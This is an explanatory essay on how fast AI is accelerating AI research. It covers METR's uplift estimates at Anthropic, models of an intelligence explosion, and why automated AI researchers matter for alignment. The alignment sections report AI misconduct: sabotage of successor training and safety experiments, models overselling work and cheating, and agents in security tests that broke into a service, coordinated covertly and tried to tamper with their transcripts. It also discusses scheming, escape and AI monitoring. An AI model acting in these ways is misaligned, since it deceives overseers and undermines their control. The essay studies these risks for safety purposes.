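The models are more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. With β at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of about 1.9x. The models also count a line of AI-written code as equal to a line a person would have written, but AI tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83x as a rough middle value, which cuts the rise in useful code from 8x to about 4.4x and the uplift to between 1.8x and 2.1x.

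Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase at Anthropic, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when the amount per person was 2.5 times its old level. That figure then jumped to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. This is a fair point, but some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. People may also enjoy coding with AI and do more of it than is good for their research.

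Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In the Cobb-Douglas version, uplift falls below 2x once less than half of the new code counts. Kwa's correction for length alone brings the share that counts close to half, so a modest amount of barely useful code would push uplift below 2x. He does show that Anthropic's data do not fit fixed proportions, the usual reason for thinking that faster coding can't help much.

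Researcher uplift is also larger than the effect on a company's overall progress, because research needs computing power as well as people. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which the speed of research and development is labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this formula, an uplift of 2.8x makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5x doubles it. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its AI-driven acceleration was "well short" of a doubling of overall progress. This is compatible with Kwa's estimate, which is of researcher uplift rather than overall progress.

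### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In the fall of 2026 METR tried to measure the end result, how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to a summary on an AI news site, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

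METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x.

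When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the second case, the figure for Anthropic alone may be more informative.

METR could also include models that Anthropic had not released, and the faster pace continues through them. This makes it much harder to argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see it that way.

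Progress was already fast in the earlier period, nearly all of which came after the April 2024 speed-up reported in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

Anthropic's progress might also have sped up because it bought more chips or hired more people. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. That is much more than the 1.15x to 1.3x that Greenblatt had predicted for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

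The public can check little of this. METR writes that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

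The removed material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check METR's finding that none would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. They cannot fully check the 80% figure either, because the benchmark trend is public but the reasons for attributing most of it to AI are largely confidential. METR's staff also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

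METR's work let outsiders compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had passed that level. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

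Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, individual researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and did not work on the assessment or see the removed evidence. Models improve through larger training runs and better methods, and faster research mainly affects the methods. If each contributed half of the old progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

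Finding better methods takes labor and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a 2x to 3x speed-up takes 4x to 9x the labor. Improvements also get harder to find over time, so keeping up the faster pace takes even more labor. Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10x, with a wide margin either way. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

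Kwa's best guess for the spring, by contrast, was about 2.5x, and it covered only coding. For both estimates to be right, uplift would have had to quadruple in about six months. It could have risen a great deal, because Anthropic's staff now have better models and use them for more than code, but it is more likely that at least one estimate is far off. The staff's own reports aren't reliable enough to show which, given how badly the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed.

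## Could automating AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the pace may not keep rising, because AI might give research only a one-time boost. An intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less, would require each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner.

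### How the loop works

AI companies make progress through hardware (more or better chips) and software (better algorithms, training data and code). AI can help with both, but hardware gains arrive slowly because factories and data centers take years to build. A company can use a better training method in its next model and put that model to work on research as soon as it is ready. Some software gains help even sooner. If engineers find a way to run a model with half the computing power, the company can immediately run twice as many copies on the same chips. For this reason, Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone.

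Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one day. The chips could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top human researchers would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all this capacity for research.

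Twenty million researchers would duplicate one another's work, wait for the same experiments to finish and use up the easy ideas, so they would not make progress thousands of times faster. An intelligence explosion depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### Returns to research effort

Economists have found that steady progress in farming, drug development and computer chips takes more and more researchers over time. To express how fast this happens in AI, they use the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of doublings of AI software performance gained per doubling of cumulative research input. Write A for software performance and R for all the research done so far, so that A is proportional to R^r. Suppose also that AI does all the research, that research labor grows in step with A, and that nothing else limits progress. Then:

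1. To double A, total research R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). At r = 1.5 that is about 1.6, and at r = 0.8 it is about 2.4.
2. Since the total grows by this factor every time, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the company has twice as much research labor.
4. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

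Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software progress currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. From that starting rate, small differences in r lead to very different outcomes.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 21 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 17 days |

Above 1 the process speeds up, and below 1 it fizzles out.

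Chan and colleagues define r slightly differently. In their model, the software level A grows at the rate dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is research labor, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much a larger workforce adds at any one time. Their r is λ/β. The threshold is still r = 1, but each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, which matches the formula above only if λ is 1.

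They use averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last. Progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

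### How little data the estimates rest on

The values of r come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025). For each of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, they compared estimates of software progress with the number of research papers, which stood in for research effort. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9.

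The 90% interval for language models, from 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so they are compatible with either an explosion or a fizzle.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. For example, the language-model count leaves out computer vision papers, even though the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by work in that field. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant. They consider the evidence for that assumption weak.

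Companies were also buying far more chips during these years, so some of the gains that the estimates credit to better software may have come from more computing power. In that case, the estimates of r are too high. Other errors lower the estimates. Most leave out improvements made after a model's first stage of training, and they count an improved model as more researchers when it may also be a better researcher.

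Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's spending and staff between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language-model training about threefold. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. The calculation leaves out the outside research that OpenAI used, so the estimate would be too low if academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's own.

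The formula itself may also fail. Economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply research labor many times over in a year or two. The formula has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it predicts almost instant progress from a sudden, very large increase in AI researchers.

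### Computing power for experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If the workforce grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers would be waiting for compute to run their experiments.

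Ho and Whitfill show how much the need for computing power could matter. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input in the Cobb-Douglas formula, doubling labor alone multiplies research input by the cube root of two, about 1.26. This cuts the effective r to a third of its value, so estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, below the 1 needed for an explosion.

The limit is harder if labor is a poorer substitute for chips than Cobb-Douglas assumes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a common version of this argument, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The formula, with equal weights on chips and labor, is

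research input = (0.5 × compute^ρ + 0.5 × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

with ρ = −0.2. As labor grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and leaves 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's input. A thousandfold increase in labor would give about a tenfold increase in input. This ceiling would still allow very fast progress for a while, since a 30-fold speed-up turns a year into about 12 days. It does mean that the workforce can't keep making up for harder problems indefinitely.

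In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies substitute labor for chips by looking at how the companies' mix of the two changed with relative prices. Both also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues explain that the answer depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. On the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion.

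Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow this way. The transformer is much better than older designs in large training runs but only slightly better in small ones, so a small test could have missed its value. But researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it.

Some improvements may also be useless without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, after which only more chips help.

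This is the most serious obstacle, because reasonable assumptions about it can push every current estimate of r below 1. METR's finding that Anthropic faces no obvious bottleneck is evidence against this obstacle, but outsiders can't check the finding.

### Data

Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of this text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

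Newer models rely more on reinforcement learning, and AI can help produce the practice problems this requires. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal AI tools to make about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made alone.

This approach suits AI research because a computer can check many of the results, whereas biology often needs slow, noisy laboratory experiments. A lack of data is therefore less likely to stop AI from getting better at AI research than at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration of this kind, in which algorithms improve faster and faster but the abilities that matter to the wider economy do not.

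### Tasks that resist automation

If half of a researcher's job is other work, faster coding alone can at most double their speed. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. The limit rises to 10x when people do 10% of the work and to 100x when they do 1%, so an explosion requires AI to keep taking over the remaining work.

According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If the 26% is a share of working time, cutting that time to zero would make the work about 1.35 times as fast. A much larger speedup would require automating the remaining 74% too, which probably includes much of the work that is hardest to check.

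Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could cause "growth spurts" that later stall. For example, if training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power and AI can make only one of them more efficient, training will always need at least half as much computing power as before. Other improvements also have low limits. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its potential can become at most twice as fast.

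A theoretical analysis by Tom Davidson and three colleagues, which Chan and colleagues cite, suggests that growth could still become explosive while people do some of the tasks, if AI takes over both software and hardware research quickly enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they will slow everything else.

### Long training runs and the time between generations

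Having more AI researchers doesn't by itself shorten a training run that takes months. Companies can work around this by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of starting again, or by finding more efficient training methods. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far these workarounds can go.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models of an explosion leave out the delay before each improvement helps to produce the next. At r = 1.5, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the simple formula gives an infinite number of doublings in about 22 months. Probably nobody in the field expects that to happen, but the equations allow it because they treat improvement as continuous, with every gain immediately contributing to the next.

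Ord instead counts rounds of the loop and calls the length of a round its generation time. If a round can't take less than some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so capability can't reach infinity in that period no matter how much each round adds. It can do so only if generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. For example, if the first round took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years.

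Some rounds of improvement would take much longer than others. AI might redesign the software around a model in seconds, improve a training process in months, and need decades to replace today's chip-printing machines. Ord thinks the time each kind of round takes will reach a minimum. The fastest rounds change only a small part of what makes a model good at research, so their gains would soon run out.

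Ord thinks progress could plausibly go through several phases. It would begin at the steady exponential rate that human researchers can manage. The rate would climb as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter, then settle at a much faster steady exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter. Finally, progress would level off as the systems approach some limit.

A minimum time to develop each new generation of AI would not make automating AI research safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stopped rising, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the previous pace.

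### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the current feedback loop. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would need it.

Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose a new model scores one point higher and raises the company's research effort by x%. Software efficiency then also rises by about x%, because efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year, which implies an r of about 1. Across past models, the index has risen by about 0.065 points for each 1% gain in efficiency. The next model would therefore gain about 0.065 × x points, which is at least one point only if x is about 15 or more.

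Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code. Over the same period, the gain in output from AI tools went from roughly nothing to the fourfold increase that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring of 2026. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, each point gained would lead to a little under 0.6 of a further point, so the improvements would shrink with every round. Passing the threshold, where each point leads to another full point, would have taken roughly a tenfold increase in output.

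The fourfold figure probably overstates the gain in research effort, and so the strength of the current loop. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has been rising. Anthropic's staff have since informally reported a gain of about 12x. Newer models also score higher than Opus 4.8, so even a 12x gain might average slightly less than 15% per point, but the most recent points could each bring a much larger gain.

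The assumption that r is about 1 is also shaky. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would mean a lower r unless software progress has sped up to match.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation "very rough" and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a research note, METR (2026) reports that Cunningham and co-author Parker Whitfill see several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

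### Why experts still disagree

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects "lossy self-improvement", in which models help to build their successors but much of the gain is lost. He made an early version of the case in 2025, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He argued that the AI systems that most outperform people, such as the Go program AlphaGo, learned in settings that consisted entirely of a game. AI research and software engineering are far more complicated and give a much weaker signal about what counts as an improvement. Lambert expected AI to become much better than people at completing a coding task or finding a bug, while the software around it stayed subject to largely the same constraints.

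He also objected to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated researchers speed up progress enormously. He argued that this would require computing efficiency and the difficulty of writing code to be the only things holding research back. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied on Interconnects that the AI systems in the scenario beat people at the whole job of AI research, so it only requires that making labor much faster could greatly speed up the field. Greenblatt thought the scenario was too optimistic about the earlier stage, when AI is superhuman only at coding, and expected a speed-up of about 3x at that stage.

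They disagree mainly about whether AI will learn to choose research directions as well as it carries them out. Lambert's argument fits the models' poor results at choosing next steps and designing AI evaluations, but newer models are better at designing evaluations, so the weakness he describes may not last.

The Georgetown workshop in July 2025 brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Most expected companies to use AI more and more in their own research. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but not on how likely it was.

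Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. They describe four versions:

- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the work, and the speed-up grows from 20% to 10x, 100x and beyond as each remaining obstacle falls.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over more and more of the work, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next one, and capabilities level off early.
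- **Amdahl's law:** AI takes over only certain tasks, such as writing code, and the rest set the pace.
- **Expanding pie:** AI takes over today's tasks, but progress keeps creating new ones that only people can do.

The same evidence can support different views. In 2025, models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. Skeptics took this as a sign that they lacked general intelligence, while others blamed clumsy software that developers would soon replace. Similarly, rapid automation of coding might mean that other research tasks will follow, or that coding was unusually easy to automate because its results are easy to check.

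Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the companies. Some thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or months of trial and error, in each new field. That delay would give governments some time to respond.

### Which measurements would settle the dispute?

| Measurement | Evidence for an explosion | Evidence for a fizzle |
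|---|---|---|
| Progress from extra AI labor with the same chips | Keeps rising as labor grows | Levels off |
| Size of experiment needed to predict full-scale results | Stays small as models grow | Grows with the models |
| Gain in research effort from each new model | Above about 15% per index point | Stays below it |
| Time between model generations | Keeps falling | Stops falling at several months |
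| Work that still needs people | Shrinks quickly | Stops shrinking, or new tasks replace the old |

The first two measurements matter most, because they would show whether limited computing power cancels out the gain from a huge AI workforce. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they achieve, and testing how well methods developed in small training runs work in large ones. Only a few organizations have enough chips for the largest tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, in which a company could vary the amount of AI labor instead of human labor, or ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

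The companies already have other useful figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth of algorithmic efficiency since 2024, the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how research spending is split among staff, data, experiments and AI agents. They found no public data on spending on AI agents for research. Ord wants companies to report their generation times, especially for the first stage of training and for reinforcement learning.

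Some popular measures would be misleading signs of an intelligence explosion. METR's time horizon could go to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, even if the model still lacked creativity or the ability to learn efficiently. A rise in monthly growth from 10% to 20% to 30% would show that progress was faster than exponential, but not that it was heading for the runaway growth in the simple equations.

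Returns measured today may not hold for far more capable systems, so even good data would leave some doubt. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out runaway growth without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. The more informative evidence is how returns change from one model to the next and how much further companies can shorten each round.

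## Why are AI systems that do AI research called pivotal for alignment?

Automated research could matter a great deal for safety even if it never sets off an intelligence explosion. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Many people who work on it see the first AI systems that can do most AI research as a turning point. Their argument has five premises:

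1. These systems will help to train their successors, so they could pass on a flaw in their aims.
2. Companies will use them internally before outsiders can examine them.
3. As they take over the work, people will lose the chance and the skill to notice errors.
4. They may be the last systems that people can check well, so safety measures have to be ready when they arrive.
5. If they are trustworthy, companies could put their labor to work on safety.

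*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written after a two-day workshop with 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government, sets out most of the dangers. The hope of using these systems for safety comes mainly from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* and from essays by Ryan Greenblatt, now Redwood Research's chief scientist.

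### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

Companies already use models to write training code, produce practice problems and grade other models' answers. Clymer and colleagues describe how a misaligned model could abuse these jobs. It could hide dangerous knowledge or goals in the text it writes for training the next model, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or insert bugs into the code. In Constitutional AI, a method in which one model judges another's answers against written principles, the judge could leave harmful behavior unreported. The next model might then have the same aims, and its developers would have test results suggesting that nothing was wrong.

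This kind of sabotage requires a model that has goals of its own and conceals them. Greenblatt describes a less dramatic problem in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work and cheated on very hard tasks. Agents that later worked on the same project often didn't flag the cheating, partly because misleading write-ups had convinced them. He suspects the models learned these habits in training and doubts they intended any sabotage. His account is one heavy user's experience, and errors spread more easily between agents on a project than from a model to its successor, but it suggests that a flaw can spread without any model planning it.

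Inheritance could also benefit people. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt describes a "Basin of Good Deference", a starting point good enough that each generation of AI would make the next one wiser and more trustworthy. He is fairly confident that something like this exists, but not that it is easy to reach. If he is right, two systems that look much alike in testing could lead to opposite outcomes because one started just inside the basin and the other just outside it.

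### In use before outsiders can look

Companies have usually focused their safety testing on the period before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this approach to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the main risk is to the customer. But a model that can break into computers can do damage while only the company's own staff are using it.

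*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, expects the most advanced AI systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Models in internal use face weaker checks than released ones. The report warns of a loop in which such models write the code for their successors and a company gradually loses control of the process without outsiders seeing it.

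Research systems fit this description better than most, because a company may never release them. But internal use of other systems can be dangerous too. Chan and colleagues describe OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. They report that the agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but coordinated over a makeshift message board and then tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

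Outsiders now have some access to the models companies use internally. When Clymer and colleagues wrote their paper, the American and British government testing institutes had no way to track these models. METR has since studied Anthropic from the inside, though with limits on what it could publish. Chan and colleagues found that reporting laws either cover internal research use poorly or don't specify what companies must report. In practice, outsiders can examine these systems early only if the company agrees.

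### Losing track of the work

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates how far people would fall behind in reading what AI agents write. If 10,000 agents each produced 1,000 tokens a second, they would write almost a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading for 40 hours a week at 250 words a minute would get through roughly 100 million words a day, so the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, that ratio would reach about a million by 2030. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can already produce ten times Lermen's starting figure.

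People don't need to read all the output of automated research, just as the head of a large laboratory doesn't read every notebook and relies on summaries from trusted colleagues. But AI systems would have to write most of the summaries, and people would need a reason to trust those too. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers give a reasonable picture in straightforward cases but can miss cheating, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind that had occurred.

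People also check a process less once it seems to work. Lermen points to studies of older automation in which double-checking declined after the first few correct results. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to find and fix problems. The evidence for this is weaker. Many programmers in METR's second trial didn't want to work without AI, but that doesn't mean they had forgotten how. At OpenAI, researchers now ask their colleagues for technical help less often, which probably gives a second person fewer chances to spot mistakes. Nobody has measured whether AI researchers are getting worse at finding errors.

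### A deadline for safety measures

Clymer and colleagues call the arrival of strong automated researchers a "natural deadline" for having safety measures ready. They recommend four safeguards tied to two thresholds.

| Safeguard | Danger it addresses | Needed by the time agents can |
|---|---|---|
| Developers thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe | Agents sabotage safety work | Automate most internal research and engineering |
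| Tools detect serious misuse of computing power by agents | Agents run secret training or weapons research on the company's chips | Automate most internal research and engineering |
| Developers quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks | Governments find out too late to respond | Improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities |
| Security stops well-funded attackers, insiders and AI systems from stealing critical software | Stolen or escaped systems keep improving elsewhere | Improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities |

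A company has crossed the research threshold when giving up its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. An uplift of more than 2x meets this definition. At Kwa's best guess of 2.5x for Anthropic, giving up the agents would cut the output of the company's researchers by 60%, while the layoffs would cut it by 50%. Anthropic may therefore have crossed the threshold by the spring of 2026, even though people still chose the projects. It had not crossed the threshold if the true uplift was below 2x.

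The threshold for catastrophic capabilities is much higher. Within about a year, agents would have to be able to gain the ability to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They could use less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and have help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues are highly uncertain whether such rapid improvement is possible and say this threshold may never be crossed.

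An April 2025 paper estimated that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If Anthropic crossed the research threshold a year later, that left too little time to prepare most of them. The paper describes the thresholds as communication tools that do not oblige anyone to act, so a company could pass one without anybody noticing.

A separate argument is that these may be the last systems people can check well. Greenblatt would hand safety work to AI systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and contain, and they are less likely to scheme, meaning to hide misaligned aims and work against people. He sees little need to start with smarter ones, because systems only as capable as top human experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people.

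Carlsmith calls a similar range of ability a "sweet spot", in which AI systems could greatly improve safety but could not, given the precautions around them, take power from humanity. If companies and governments can slow AI development for only a limited time, doing so in this range would help more than doing so earlier, because capable systems could use the time to work on safety. Carlsmith isn't sure that this range exists, or that AI will stay in it long enough to be useful. He also notes that slowing down early might make it easier to slow down again, because people would have had practice.

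Human checking may already have reached its limits without a disaster. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), published on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that AI has passed the level at which reliable human supervision can keep it safe, yet alignment is still improving. One reason is that models show little sign of scheming, so developers can use them to monitor other models. This makes passing the deadline look less dangerous, but only while models remain honest monitors. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and say that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

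### Putting their labor into safety

Carlsmith's case for using these systems rests on two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI does more of the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, AI that is safe to use improves the methods for keeping AI safe, so that more capable AI can be used safely. He wants safety work to outpace capability work or hold it back. If only capability work benefits from AI labor, he expects people to quickly end up with systems they can't control, unless companies slow down a great deal. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once it improves itself.

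The most important use of AI labor for safety would be automated alignment research, which Carlsmith treats separately in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. But AI could also fix security flaws in software, which would leave an escaped AI system with fewer computers to break into. It could forecast the effects of a new model before a company trains it, or help rival countries verify an agreement to slow down AI development. AI labor could therefore improve safety even if AI turned out to be bad at alignment research.

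Carlsmith takes three objections especially seriously. People may be unable to judge whether the safety work is any good. Power-seeking AI systems may sabotage safety work while doing other work well. And any system capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over. Lermen expects automation to favor capability research because safety work is harder to judge. A program can score code or mathematics, but it is much harder to score whether a system is honest.

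As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believed that people could not solve alignment at their current ability, so they wanted humanity to find ways of enhancing human intelligence first. That would probably require a long global pause in AI development, which Carlsmith doubts is achievable. He thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labor before trying very seriously to use it well.

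### Could another kind of system be dangerous first?

An AI system doesn't have to be good at AI research to be dangerous. Carlsmith acknowledges that human researchers could, without much help from AI, build the systems that take power from people. A model could also help someone make a biological weapon. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking long before it is superhuman in general. OpenAI's Astra may have reached the company's "critical" level for hacking while AI research still depended on people.

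Defenders of the focus reply that automated research would make the other dangers arrive sooner. Clymer and colleagues call one result "adaptation lag", in which capabilities change too quickly for safety measures and governments to keep up. Research ability may also come earlier than most other skills, because companies are trying especially hard to develop it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt said he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats people at every job around 2033.

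This reply works well against the claim that some other general AI system will be the first to threaten human control, but less well for hacking and biological weapons. In those areas, a specialized ability can do great harm before research is fully automated, so protections are needed before then.

### Is progress too gradual for a turning point?

Barak sees AI capabilities growing exponentially at a steady rate, perhaps faster recently, and alignment improving steadily but not enough. He expects alignment to take many rounds of experiments, with AI helping in each, and doesn't believe it is missing one clever idea that an automated researcher could supply. He also rejects waiting for AI to solve alignment, because companies will keep giving AI higher-stakes work in the meantime, including capability research.

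A related disagreement is over the need for a "pivotal act", a single action, taken with the help of a powerful AI system, that would make the world much safer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2022 that the risk can fall a great deal without any single pivotal act. Carlsmith agrees that many small improvements by many people and AI systems could have the same effect.

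Greenblatt allows that the change could be gradual. A company could trust AI with some tasks while people kept control of others, and he expects this to be important well before AI takes over all safety work. For example, if AI systems were reliable at everything except strategy, people could keep making strategic decisions until later systems improved. Clymer and colleagues also doubt that automation will take developers by surprise. They recommend that developers track how much code AI agents write, how long the tasks the agents complete would take a person, and how useful staff find them, and that they tighten security as these measures rise.

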